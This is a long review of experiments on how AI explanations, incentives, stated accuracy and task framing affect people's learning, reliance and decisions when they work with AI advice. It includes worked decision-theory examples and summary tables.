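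Participants' written descriptions provide better evidence of harm. After the post-test, participants described each style in their own words, and a language model graded the descriptions. People who had seen wrong explanations scored 55%, compared with 62% for the AI-only group (p = 0.046) and 57% for the no-AI group. Wrong explanations may have left people able to recognize the buildings but less able to say what distinguishes them. This interpretation rests on one borderline result, though, and on a measure that had no pre-test.

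This is also the only one of the four studies on learning a task to include both a no-AI group and an AI-only group. Its result for correct explanations is more surprising, because people who saw only the AI's answers improved by 13.7 points, the same as people who also saw correct explanations. With groups of 40, the study could easily have missed a modest difference, but it found no sign that the explanations taught anything the answers alone did not.

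### Why one study found no lasting benefit

Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann (2024), in *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?*, ran a much larger experiment and found no retained learning. Their 1,200 participants sorted photographs of wild bees into three similar species, first 10 alone, then 10 with an AI, then 10 alone again. Two of the six groups saw just the AI's prediction, with or without its confidence. Two others also saw small image patches marked as relevant or irrelevant, and the last two saw three similar photographs that the AI had classified the same way. All the groups improved by about the same amount with the AI, but afterwards they were no more accurate than at the start.

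People who had seen explanations did no better afterwards than people who had seen only predictions, which is good evidence that the explanations added nothing. The experiment is only weak evidence that people learned nothing, because no group worked without the AI throughout. If tiredness lowered everyone's scores in the last 10 photographs, as it may have in the building study, it could have hidden some real learning. Chiaburu and colleagues mention tiredness as a possible factor, but their design could not measure it.

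| | Meals | Exercises | Buildings | Bees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form of explanation | One fact in a sentence | Reasons in words | Reasons in words | Image patches or similar photographs |
| AI's answers | All right | 71% right | All right | Some wrong |
| No-AI comparison | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI-only comparison | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Learning found | Only when there was no recommendation | Most with contrastive explanations | Yes, with or without explanations | None |

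The results probably differ partly because the explanations took different forms. A sentence about avocados states a fact that also answers a later question, whereas a highlighted patch of a bee shows people where to look and leaves them to work out the rule themselves. People who saw similar photographs may not have tried to work out a rule. They accepted 63% or 69% of the AI's wrong predictions, depending on how the system had picked the photographs, while people who saw only the prediction accepted 47%.

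That can't be the whole reason, because people learned about buildings from the AI's answers alone but apparently did not learn about bees that way. The AI's errors may have made the bee labels harder to learn from. Motivation may also have differed, because the building study paid a bonus for every correct answer, while the bee study paid six cents per set of tasks. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time.

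The studies disagree less about explanations than their headline results suggest. Both studies that included a group shown only the AI's answer found that adding an ordinary explanation made no detectable difference to how accurate people were later, without the AI's help. The clearest gains from explanations came when researchers left out the AI's recommendation or wrote the explanation to address a mistake people were likely to make.

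### Learning about the AI

People can also learn how the AI itself works, which forward simulation tests. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, asked 200 people to predict whether a simulated AI would put a jagged curve in class A or class B. The answer depended on whether one short stretch of the curve contained a peak or a valley. Random noise created similar peaks and valleys elsewhere, so a coloured overlay marked the stretch that the AI had supposedly used, without revealing the class.

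Participants practised on 20 curves and saw the AI's answer after each prediction. They then predicted its answers for 20 more curves without being shown them. A forward simulation test has to withhold the answers, because otherwise people could read them off the screen.

The researchers also varied how correct the overlay was. In the four groups, it covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the stretch that mattered, and the rest of the overlay fell on an irrelevant part of the curve.

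| Correctness of overlay | Accuracy in the test | Participants who could describe the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% correctness than at 100%, but the difference between 85% and 100% could be due to chance. Accuracy differed little between 70% and 55% correctness, and Baer and colleagues could rule out a drop of 10 points or more.

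The averages combine people who learned the task with people who didn't. With a fully correct overlay, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 80% right, while many others stayed near chance. Only 12 of those 23 could describe the rule. The group's average was reliably above chance by the seventh practice trial, so those who learned did so quickly. Some participants also overestimated their understanding. In the group with the least correct overlay, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, though the group did barely better than guessing.

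The overlay stayed on the screen during the test, so this experiment measures how well people could use an explanation to predict the AI, not what they would remember about the AI without one. There was also no group without an overlay, so it is unclear whether the least correct overlays were just unhelpful or made people's predictions worse by drawing attention to the wrong place.

The simulated AI also always followed the true rule, so learning about the AI was the same as learning the task. A study of an AI that makes mistakes would need separate post-tests for what users learned about the AI and what they learned about the task.

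### People who choose to get help

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) shows why comparing people who asked for help with people who didn't can mislead when a system gives help only on request. The 124 people in the analysis solved puzzles by using five logical clues to put six objects in order. They worked alone for about 8 minutes, then for 20 minutes in which some of them could ask an AI for help, then alone again. Each request revealed the correct position of one object, so the AI gave away part of the answer without explaining anything.

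In the last phase, people who had asked for help placed 3.42 objects correctly per minute, and people who hadn't placed 3.86. People who find the puzzles hard have more reason to ask for help and would probably have been slower at the end anyway, so this gap doesn't show that the help held them back. When Wu and colleagues took people's initial ability into account, the number of requests had no association with how much they improved.

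The experiment also had a random element that avoids this problem. Participants earned one point for each solved puzzle, and those with AI were randomly assigned to lose either 0.1 or 0.18 points each time they asked it for help. A third group had no AI. People with AI still chose whether to ask, and the groups performed about equally well in the first phase. The comparison has to include everyone in each group, because leaving out those who never asked for help would reintroduce self-selection.

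| Group | Participants | Average requests | Improvement in correct objects per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42 | 0 | 1.95 |
| High-cost help | 39 | 3.33 | 1.66 |
| Low-cost help | 43 | 6.67 | 1.32 |

People improved less when help was cheaper. If the price affected learning only by changing how often people asked for help, each request reduced improvement by about 0.1 objects per minute. This estimate divides the differences in improvement between groups by the differences in requests. In the last phase, all three groups were about equally accurate, but people who had had cheap help were slower, taking 112 seconds per puzzle compared with 92 for the no-AI group.

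The figures are too noisy to rely on. The difference in improvement between the low-cost and no-AI groups only just reaches p < 0.10, even on a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the expected direction. The evidence for a difference in requests between the two prices is no stronger.

Wu and colleagues also found that people who spent more of the middle phase working on their own before asking improved more. This is plausible, and it fits what happened when people had to work out the better meal themselves. But participants chose how long to try before asking, so this finding has the same weakness as the comparison between people who asked and people who didn't. A study of on-demand explanations could use the random price, or randomly vary how many clicks it takes to open an explanation, and then compare everyone's unaided work afterwards.

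## What participants must know for their decisions to be judged

The studies so far judged decisions by comparing participants' answers with the right ones. That works when people sort photographs of buildings, because they know their job is to name the correct style, but it works less well when the outcome is uncertain. Someone choosing whether to book a flight has to weigh how likely a delay is against how much it would matter, and a sensible choice can still turn out badly. Before researchers call such a choice a mistake, they need to establish what the best choice was and whether participants had the information to find it.

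*Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2025) proposes a test for whether a study gives participants enough information for their decisions to be judged. A study has a complete framing, or in the paper's terms a well-defined decision problem, if an ideal reasoner who takes in everything the study provides and makes no errors could work out the best response. If even the ideal reasoner would have to guess, researchers can't use the results to show that people are biased or rely on the AI too much.

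### The parts of a decision problem

The test comes from statistical decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty. A decision problem has five parts.

| Part | Symbol | In a study about booking flights |
|---|---|---|
| States: the possible facts that determine how an action turns out | θ | The flight is late or on time |
| Actions: the choices open to the participant | a | Book or decline |
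| Signal: what the participant sees before choosing | v | The flight's details, the AI's prediction and any explanation |
| Data-generating model: how often each signal occurs together with each state | π(v, θ) | For example, 8% of all flights are late and come with an AI warning |
| Scoring rule: the score for each action in each state | S(a, θ) | Money for booking or declining a flight that is late or on time |

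Finding the best response takes two steps. The ideal reasoner first uses the signal to work out how likely each state is:

q(θ) = π(v, θ) / Σ π(v, θ′)

Here q(θ) is the posterior belief, the probability of state θ given the signal v. The symbol Σ means a sum over every possible state θ′. The formula gives the share of cases with this signal in which the state is θ.

Suppose 10% of flights are late, and the AI warns of a delay on 80% of late flights and 20% of on-time ones. Then 8% of all flights are late with a warning and 18% are on time with a warning. The chance that a flight with a warning is late is 8 / (8 + 18), or 31%.

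The second step is to choose the action with the highest expected score:

a_opt = the action a that maximizes Σ q(θ) × S(a, θ)

The sum again covers every state, so each score counts in proportion to how likely its state is.

Participants therefore need to know the states, the actions and the scoring rule, and enough about the data-generating model to get from the signal to q. Researchers can convey the model in several ways. They can state how common each state is (the base rate, or prior) and how often the AI is right in each. If the signals are too varied to describe, as with photographs, researchers can show a sample of earlier cases with the AI's predictions and the true outcomes, from which the ideal reasoner estimates π. Or the display can give the probability of each state directly, so participants don't have to work out q from the signal.

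### When the best choice counts as wrong

Hullman and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary flight-booking study that uses the following scoring rule, in dollars.

| | Flight on time | Flight late |
|---|---|---|
| Book | 0.5 | −1 |
| Decline | −0.5 | 0.8 |

If q is the chance of a delay, the expected scores are:

book: 0.5 × (1 − q) − 1 × q = 0.5 − 1.5q

decline: −0.5 × (1 − q) + 0.8 × q = −0.5 + 1.3q

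Booking is better when 0.5 − 1.5q is greater than −0.5 + 1.3q. That means 2.8q must be less than 1, so q must be below about 36%.

If a flight has a 40% chance of delay, booking it has an expected score of −0.10 and declining it has an expected score of 0.02, so a participant who declines is right. But a researcher who measures plain accuracy will count declining as correct only if the flight turns out to be late. Over 100 such flights, a participant who always declines would expect to earn $2 and be 40% accurate, while one who always books would expect to lose $10 and be 60% accurate. Accuracy gives the higher rank to the participant who makes worse decisions whenever the chance of delay is between 36% and 50%.

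A mismatch between pay and analysis can also distort the probabilities that participants report. Suppose researchers pay people less the further their forecast is from the outcome, counting a late flight as 100% and an on-time one as 0%. Someone who believes a flight has a 40% chance of being late can expect to be off by 48 points on average if they report 40%, but by only 40 if they report 0%. Participants who understand the pay will report 0%, and a researcher could easily mistake this for overconfidence. Squaring the distance solves the problem because an honest report then has the lowest average penalty. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule. Hullman and colleagues recommend using one whenever researchers plan to analyse the answers under a different rule.

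Even with the right rule, one outcome is weak evidence of whether a decision was good. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, describe two identical loan applications for which an AI makes the same recommendation. One borrower repays and the other defaults. If reliance is appropriate only when the AI turns out to be right, following it was appropriate for one application and inappropriate for the other, though nobody could have told them apart. Fok and Weld would instead judge reliance by whether the AI could be expected to do better than the person, given the information available at the time.

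Grading by outcomes can also lead researchers to the wrong diagnosis. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) note that people with an AI often do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. This suggests that people should follow the AI more. Yet researchers find that most of the lost accuracy comes from people accepting wrong advice, and they call this overreliance. Someone who followed a very good AI every time would accept all of its errors, but could still do better than someone who tried to pick them out.

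### Explanations that fill a gap in the instructions

Hullman and colleagues also describe a flawed version of the flight study. Its 500 participants each judge 20 flights, starting with $10 and losing 50 cents for every late flight they book or on-time flight they decline. They see each flight's details, the AI's prediction and its confidence, and know that the AI is 80% accurate. One group also sees how much each detail contributed to the prediction. Participants don't know how often flights are late and get no feedback on outcomes. The explanation group follows wrong predictions more often, so the study's researchers conclude that explanations cause overreliance.

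The states, actions and scoring rule are clear in this study, but participants can't tell from an accuracy of 80% what to do about a warning. As an invented example, suppose the AI is right about 80% of late flights and 80% of on-time ones, so it is 80% accurate however common delays are. Suppose also, for simplicity, that participants have only its prediction to go on and book every flight that comes without a warning.

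| Per 100 flights | If 10 are late | If 50 are late |
|---|---|---|
| Correct warnings | 8 | 40 |
| False warnings | 18 | 10 |
| Chance of delay after a warning | 31% | 80% |
| Best response to a warning | Book anyway | Decline |
| Correct decisions by someone who heeds every warning | 80 | 80 |
| Correct decisions by someone who ignores every warning | 90 | 50 |

An explanation might start from the average share of late flights and show how each detail moves the estimate up or down. People who see it learn the base rate, while people in the AI-only condition have to guess it.

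If 10% of flights are late and the AI-only group guesses that half are, it will heed every warning and be right 80% of the time. The explanation group will know to ignore the warnings and be right 90% of the time, so the explanation will appear to improve accuracy by 10 percentage points.

If half the flights are late and the AI-only group guesses that 10% are, it will ignore the AI's warnings and be right half the time. It will also accept 10 of the AI's 20 errors, the late flights the AI gave no warning about. The explanation group will follow the warnings and be right 80% of the time, but it will accept all 20 errors. A researcher who looked only at the AI's wrong predictions would report that overreliance had doubled, even though the explanation group made the best decisions possible and the AI-only group's accuracy was 30 points lower.

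In both cases, stating the base rate in the instructions would have removed the difference. The explanation did cause the difference, assuming the researchers assigned people to groups at random. But participants benefited from a fact about flights that the researchers had left out, and could have ignored everything the explanation showed about the AI's reasons. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) prove more generally that an explanation computed from a case's details and the AI's prediction adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who already has both and knows the data-generating model.

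Whether a confidence score fills the gap depends on what the score means. If 75% means that the AI is right about three-quarters of all flights with that score, it could still be much better at one kind of prediction than the other. Among 100 such flights, it might predict that 70 will be on time and be right about 63, and predict that 30 will be late and be right about only 12. If the penalties for the two kinds of error are equal, a participant who sees a warning with 75% confidence should then book, because only 40% of the flights with that warning are late. Hullman and colleagues propose giving participants the probability that the prediction is correct for this particular flight, and telling them that this is what the number means.

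### Five ways to fall short of the best response

When the framing is complete, researchers can ask why participants scored lower than the ideal reasoner. Hullman and colleagues name four sources of loss, one for each step from the instructions to the choice, and a fifth, which is misunderstanding the task.

| Source | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prior loss | The participant starts from the wrong base rate | Believes that half of all flights are late when 10% are |
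| Receiver loss | The participant misreads or overlooks part of the signal | Takes a bar that lowers the chance of delay for one that raises it |
| Updating loss | The participant combines the base rate and the signal wrongly | Knows that 10% of flights are late, but thinks a warning from an 80% accurate AI means an 80% chance of delay |
| Optimization loss | The participant's action doesn't fit their belief | Correctly puts the chance of delay at 40%, but books under the first scoring rule |
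| Misunderstanding | The participant is solving a different problem | Thinks the task is to guess what the AI will predict |

Several changes that happen during a session belong in this table. People who are still learning to read an explanation suffer receiver loss, which shrinks with practice. Slips caused by tiredness or inattention count as optimization loss, which probably grows as the session goes on. An explanation could reduce any of the losses, but researchers need to know which loss occurred before they choose a remedy. If people have the wrong base rate, a sentence in the instructions may help more than a better explanation, whereas a display that people misread needs a redesign.

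This analysis fails if the framing is incomplete. Prior loss, for example, comes from the difference between the participant's base rate and the one the researchers used in their analysis. If the researchers never revealed theirs, the difference doesn't measure how well the participant reasons. Participants will also make different assumptions about the missing information, which adds variation unrelated to the explanation. Hullman and colleagues call this "heterogeneity by design".

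Misunderstanding the task can contribute to all the other losses, and it can happen even when the instructions are complete, because people skim them. A study that tests whether explanations reduce updating loss therefore also tests whether participants understood the task.

Hullman and colleagues leave open how best to measure each loss separately. For studies in which participants answer once before seeing the AI's advice, Guo, Wu and colleagues offer a coarser method that focuses on trials where the person and the AI disagree. Reliance loss comes from siding with the AI too often or too rarely overall, and discrimination loss comes from siding with it on the wrong trials. If the ideal reasoner would side with the AI on six of ten disagreements, and a participant also does so six times but chooses the trials poorly, the whole shortfall is discrimination loss. The method measures both losses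 in points, so a wrong choice between two nearly equal options adds little to the loss.

### How many studies give participants enough information

To see how common complete framing is, Hullman and colleagues checked 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions, sampled at random from an earlier survey. Seven were about perceptions or matters of taste, such as reactions to music recommendations, and had no right answers to judge people by. The other 39 had right answers, and all of them included conclusions about how well people had decided.

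| Could an ideal reasoner find the best response? | Studies |
|---|---|
| Yes, in every condition | 7 (18%) |
| Only in some conditions | 3 (8%) |
| No | 25 (64%) |
| The paper doesn't give enough detail to tell | 4 (10%) |

Only 7 of the 39 studies used the same scoring rule to pay participants and to analyse their decisions. Of the rest, 25 did not, one did so in some of its experiments, and 6 gave too little detail to tell. Fourteen studies paid a flat amount in all or most conditions, which gave participants no financial reason to prefer one answer to another.

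Only four studies both had a complete framing and used a single scoring rule. Counting all four is lenient, because one paid participants a flat amount, and Hullman and colleagues point out that researchers who do this must use some other rule to judge the answers.

The beer review study met the framing requirement but not the scoring one, probably because it analysed average accuracy but paid a bonus that nobody could earn by copying the AI. Participants therefore had some reason to overrule the AI even when it was slightly more likely than they were to be right.

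Some studies gave participants enough information, but the information was misleading. Most often, the researchers stated the AI's accuracy on one set of cases and then showed participants a set on which its accuracy was different. Participants who also get outcome feedback can notice the mismatch. Other researchers judged decisions against a standard of 100% accuracy when even an ideal reasoner would have made errors.

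The exact counts depend on judgement. Two researchers divided the studies between them and discussed the difficult ones, so most studies probably had only one coder. In a January 2024 blog post, Jessica Hullman reported an earlier count of the same number of papers, in which 35 were relevant and 6 of those (17%) gave participants enough information. In the final paper, 26% of studies had a complete framing in at least one condition. The paper also states that, at best, over 70% of studies gave participants no chance to do well, but that figure includes the four unclear cases. The share that certainly failed is 64%.

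The coding guide also counts ranking one condition above another as a conclusion about flaws in people's decisions. A study could therefore be among the 39 without claiming that anyone was biased. The audit shows that most studies gave participants too little information to support a claim of bias, but it doesn't show how many studies made that claim.

The sample is also old. Hullman and colleagues date it to 2018–2021, though their list includes three papers from 2013, 2015 and 2017. The newest studies are about five years old and predate the wide use of chatbots based on large language models.

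A later review, *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026), examined pay in 97 studies of crowd workers published up to November 2023, some of which came from the same survey. Only 52 mentioned a bonus. The other 45 mentioned only a base payment or didn't mention pay, so their participants may have had no scoring rule beyond a request to do their best.

Only five of the 97 papers discussed how the researchers had explained the incentives to participants. In one, a tutorial taught the scoring rule and a quiz checked that people had understood it. In another, the researchers promised $2 to at least the top half of participants and then paid it to everyone. Five is a minimum, because other researchers may have explained the incentives carefully without reporting it.

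Researchers have continued to grade decisions by outcomes. In the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, most of them from 2023 to 2025, the main measures of reliance all depend on marking the AI's advice as right or wrong. Two of these measures, introduced in 2023, count how often people switch to correct advice and how often they keep their own correct answer when the AI is wrong. Ten of the 22 studies used at least one of the two. The review doesn't show how many of the studies had a complete framing, so we can't tell from it whether the problem that Hullman and colleagues found has become less common.

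### Whether studies should leave things out to be realistic

One objection is that real decisions rarely come with a base rate and a scoring rule. Doctors and travellers rely on experience and on goals they may never have put into words. A study that states everything explicitly could measure how people solve a puzzle they would never meet outside the study.

Hullman and colleagues reply that leaving details out of a study doesn't make participants act on the details they would have in real life. A traveller may look closely at a flight because she has an important event to get to, but a participant has no such event and has to guess what the researchers want. Participants will guess differently, and there is no reason to expect their combined responses to resemble real behaviour.

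Their example is an imaginary study of election forecasts. Participants support an assigned party in ten elections and choose each time whether to vote, which costs nothing. They earn 25 cents whenever their candidate wins a simulated election. Their votes have no effect on the simulation, but the instructions don't make this clear, and some people will assume that their votes count. The researchers find that the closeness of the race affects turnout most when the forecast is animated, and conclude that animation leads to better voting decisions. But because voting has no cost or benefit, no decision in the study is better than any other.

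A complete framing is necessary for judging participants' decisions, but it doesn't make those decisions worth studying. If the researchers in this study charged 25 cents for voting and explained that votes had no effect, the best response would be never to vote. The study would then measure confusion about the task instead of anything about elections.

Another version of the objection is that participants already know something about the subject, such as which flights tend to be late. Hullman and colleagues answer that researchers would then be testing whether people's existing beliefs match one dataset. This can also be unfair when pay depends on the result. A better approach is to ask for each person's own prediction first and treat it as part of the information. Participants then choose between that prediction and the AI's, and researchers can determine which was the better choice.

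Some decisions may be impossible to specify this way. One commenter on the blog post, who had studied patients whose condition suddenly worsens, wrote that the possible actions range from hanging a bag of fluids to calling an emergency team. It is also hard to establish whether the AI was right, because patients who respond to treatment never have the outcome it predicted. For situations like this, Hullman and colleagues suggest describing what people do without grading it. Researchers can also find out what real users want, then give participants in a later experiment a scoring rule based on those goals.

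The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they are defending different claims. Hullman and colleagues accept that a randomized study with incomplete instructions can show that an explanation changed how often people followed the AI or answered correctly. But such a study can't show that either group decided badly. Researchers can still report overreliance as a count of wrong outputs that people followed, but they can't treat a higher count as evidence of poorer judgement.

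The realistic study is sometimes more useful. If real travellers don't know how often flights are late, an explanation that reveals it could give them the same 10-point gain as in the invented example, and a study with complete instructions would not measure that gain. But this argument depends on participants resembling real users, so it is weak for crowd workers doing an unfamiliar task. About 45% of the studies Raees and Papangelis reviewed used tasks that were not relevant to their participants' expertise.

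## How the task, incentives and stated facts change the result

Two studies can test the same explanation and get different results because they ask participants a different question, tell them different facts or pay them differently. Some experiments change one of these elements at a time. Most of them measure how the change affects people's performance or reliance overall, which is not enough to show that it changes the explanation effect. For that, researchers need at least four groups: AI-only and with explanations, each under both versions of the study. They can then compare two differences:

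change in explanation effect = (with explanation − AI-only, version 1) − (with explanation − AI-only, version 2)

Of the experiments below, only two, both using mazes, have all four groups.

### Predicting the AI or making the decision

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports two online experiments that used the same 24 pictures of plates of food. Both asked whether fat made up at least a certain share of the nutrients on each plate. In the first, 183 people predicted how a simulated AI would answer (a forward simulation test). In the second, 102 people answered the question themselves, most of them with the AI's recommendation in view. The AI answered correctly for 75% of the plates.

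The researchers compared two kinds of explanation. One showed four plates the AI had identified as similar, and the other listed the main ingredients it had recognized. Each person who got explanations saw one kind for 12 plates and the other for the remaining 12, and the researchers balanced the order.

| | Predicting, with examples | Predicting, with ingredients | Deciding, with examples | Deciding, with ingredients |
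|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI erred | 40% | 41% | 63% | 48% |
| Average trust (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Preferred this kind | 62% | 38% | 37% | 63% |

From the first experiment alone, a researcher would have concluded that the two kinds of explanation worked equally well and that people liked examples better. When people made the decision themselves, examples helped them catch more of the AI's errors (a 15-point gap, p = 0.01), yet they trusted and preferred the ingredient lists. A researcher who compared only overall accuracy would also have missed this gap. The AI erred on only six plates, and people did slightly better with ingredient lists on the other 18, so the averages were about 74% and 73%.

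Success at one task didn't predict success at the other, probably because only predicting the AI's answer forces people to study the explanation. Someone making the decision can accept the recommendation without reading the explanation. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people did this more with ingredient lists because checking them took more thought. The tasks also require opposite responses to the AI's errors. If the AI has mistaken beets for bacon, someone predicting its answer has to go along with the mistake, while someone making the decision has to reject it.

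Scores on the prediction task are also hard to interpret. Participants could see each plate's true fat content, so someone who ignored the explanations and assumed the AI was always right would have scored 75%, higher than the actual average of 64%.

The comparison between the two kinds of explanation is solid because the same people saw both. The comparison between tasks is weaker because it is between two separate experiments, which paid different amounts ($2 and $5). The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference between tasks, but pay could have contributed.

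In the decision experiment, 19 people saw the AI's output without explanations. They were right 68% of the time, compared with 74% for people who saw explanations (p = 0.02). The evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests, because the group without explanations was small and the test treated each person's 24 answers as independent. Together, the two experiments suggest that which of two explanations works better depends on the task. They can't show whether the effect of having an explanation also depends on the task, because the prediction experiment had no group without explanations.

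### How hard the task is

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), which reports maze experiments, argues that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against the benefit of being right. An explanation should then reduce overreliance only if it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone.

In the first experiment, 340 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested the right exit 80% of the time. Half the participants saw only the suggestion, and the other half also saw the path to that exit highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted path went through a wall. Some people worked on small mazes (10 × 10 squares) and medium ones (25 × 25), and others on large ones (50 × 50).

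The highlights reduced overreliance on the AI when the mazes were large and took a lot of work to solve unaided. They made no detectable difference on small mazes, which people can solve almost as quickly as they can check a path. Both results come from one study, and both are about the effect of the explanations themselves.

These results don't quite establish that the effect changed with maze size. On the statistical model's scale, the estimated reduction was 0.16 for small mazes, 0.92 for medium ones and 1.74 for large ones. The interval for small mazes runs from −1.68 to 2.17, so the effect could have been as large for them as for large mazes. The pattern matches the researchers' prediction, but the true effect could be the same size in two conditions even if it is clear in only one.

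The form of the explanation mattered too. Another 170 people got the same path in words ("left, up, right"). On both medium and large mazes, they overrelied more than people who saw the path highlighted. They did no better than people who got only the suggestion. The researchers recruited this group later, so the comparison wasn't randomized. In a follow-up with 15 people, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and no one accepted a wrong suggestion.

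### What participants hear about the AI's accuracy

Vasconcelos and colleagues told participants nothing about the AI's accuracy, because a stated figure can change how much people trust the AI. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach had measured this effect in three randomized experiments, reported in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019).

In the first, 1,994 people predicted whether speed-dating participants would want to see their dates again. For each of 40 cases, they gave an answer, saw the AI's prediction and could then change their answer. Some people read that the AI had been 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate on earlier cases, and others got no figure. Everyone saw the same 40 predictions. Halfway through, a screen showed them their own accuracy so far and the AI's, which was always 80%.

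People who had read that the AI was 90% or 95% accurate switched to its answer more often than the rest, though everyone used the same AI. Stated accuracy accounted for 6.1% of the variation between people in how often they switched before the halfway screen, and 1.4% after it. Experience with the AI had weakened the stated figure's influence but not removed it.

The other two experiments varied how accurate the AI was in practice. In one, with 757 people, a stated accuracy of 60% or 90% affected reliance after people had seen the AI get everything right, but had no detectable effect after they had seen it score 55%. In the last experiment, 1,042 people read that the AI was 50% or 90% accurate, then saw it score 55%, 80% or 100% on the first 20 cases. Everyone saw the same AI predictions for the final 20 cases. People relied on the AI more if it had done better earlier, whichever figure they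 had read. Stated accuracy also affected reliance at every level of observed accuracy in this experiment, where the gap between the stated figures was wider.

Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) extended the design in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* to study how people combine these two figures with the AI's confidence in each prediction.

A stated accuracy figure alone can change how often people follow the AI, so an explanation study should give it to every group. Nobody in Yin's three experiments saw an explanation, so it is still unclear whether a higher or lower figure would also change the effect of explanations.

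### What participants know that the AI doesn't

People can improve on an AI's answers when they have information it lacks. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) credits Hemmer and colleagues with identifying differences in information and ability as two sources of this kind of gain. In one of their studies, people estimating house prices could also look at pictures of the houses.

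*Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2022) tested whether telling people what information an AI lacks helps them. The 664 participants estimated house prices using eight facts about each house and an estimate from an AI that used only five of those facts. The AI didn't have the number of full bathrooms, the type of heating, or a rating of the house's materials and finish.

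The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups. One group heard nothing about the facts the AI was missing, another heard about them once at the start, and the third got a reminder with every house. All three saw all eight facts themselves, so they differed only in what they knew about the AI. Everyone practised on 12 houses, learning the true price after each one, and then estimated the prices of 12 more without feedback.

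All three groups had smaller average errors than the AI, by about $17,500 with no prompt, $15,600 with one prompt and $20,200 with constant reminders. Neither kind of prompt made people significantly more accurate than no prompt. Among the 492 people with less experience of browsing homes for sale, the single prompt increased errors. It may have encouraged them to adjust the AI's estimates without showing them how.

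The constant reminders did change how people reached their answers. The 172 more experienced participants combined the AI's estimate with the missing facts more consistently when they got reminders. Without reminders, some ignored the AI because they decided it was missing too much to be useful.

Holstein and colleagues suggest that accuracy didn't improve because people could learn from practice which facts mattered, and eight facts are few enough to check one by one. Even participants who weren't told about the AI's gaps learned to take the number of bathrooms and the materials rating into account. A study with 50 facts or no practice might find a larger benefit from telling people about the gaps.

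Background information about the environment in which people are making decisions may be more useful. In *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (2024), it helped people work out when and how an imperfect AI went wrong.

An explanation that lists the facts that influenced the AI's estimate can also help users infer which facts the AI lacks. The house-price experiment showed that knowing this can change people's reasoning without making them more accurate. But it had no condition with explanations, so it can't show how much of an explanation's effect might come from this knowledge.

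### What participants get paid for

Checking an AI takes effort, and a study's pay determines whether that effort is worthwhile. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, put this into a formula. Suppose a participant earns a reward for a right answer, pays a penalty for a wrong one, and can either accept the AI's answer or work out their own. Working it out has a cost in effort, which the formula expresses in money. Accepting then has at least as high an expected payoff when

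chance the AI is right ≥ chance the person would be right − effort cost / (reward + penalty)

Suppose a correct answer earns 6 pence, a wrong answer carries no penalty, and participants value the effort of working out an answer at 1 penny. They should then accept the AI's answer even if the AI is up to 1/6, or about 17 percentage points, less accurate than they are. If the AI is right 70% of the time and the participant would be right 85% of the time, accepting is worth 4.2 pence on average, while working it out is worth 4.1 pence after subtracting the effort. The participant should therefore accept the AI's answer, but a researcher who ignored effort would call this overreliance.

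With flat pay, the reward and penalty are both zero, so participants have no financial reason to make an effort. If money were all that mattered, they should accept every answer, however bad the AI is. Many people also want to be right, to help the researchers or to avoid having their work rejected, but each person decides how much these goals matter, and the researchers don't know what they decided. So even when the instructions describe the task fully, flat pay doesn't define how participants should weigh accuracy against effort. Both nutrition experiments used flat pay. Researchers who use other schemes don't necessarily choose them carefully either. Kaur and colleagues found that most papers don't explain how the researchers decided how much to pay.

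Three experiments have tested whether larger rewards reduce reliance on an AI. Each randomized either which pay level a person got or the order in which each person got both levels.

| Study | People analysed | Pay compared | Effect of higher pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | 1,994 | $1.50 flat, or the same plus 10 cents per correct answer | None detected on reliance |
| Vasconcelos and colleagues | 114 | 1 cent or 50 cents per correct maze | Less overreliance |
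| Johnson | 52 | Promised bonus of up to £1.50 or £4.50 | More overreliance |

The third result comes from *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2025), in which participants diagnosed a made-up disease in computer-generated creatures. The AI was right on 28 of 40 cases. People with more at stake spent longer on each case but accepted more of the AI's wrong diagnoses. They couldn't have been copying the AI for the money, because the larger bonus fell to zero at 75% accuracy and copying would have given them only 70%. The study is small, and it changed several things at once. The higher-stakes group needed greater accuracy for the full bonus and read that the disease was life-threatening.

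The results may differ because effort helps more with some tasks than others. People willing to trace a path through a maze can check the AI's answer, but thinking harder is less likely to reveal whether two strangers will want to meet again. Johnson suggests that participants found it hard to verify their own diagnoses and deferred to the AI under pressure. The explanation fits earlier work by Ho and colleagues, cited by Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, showing that pay for performance improves quality only on tasks where more effort leads to better work.

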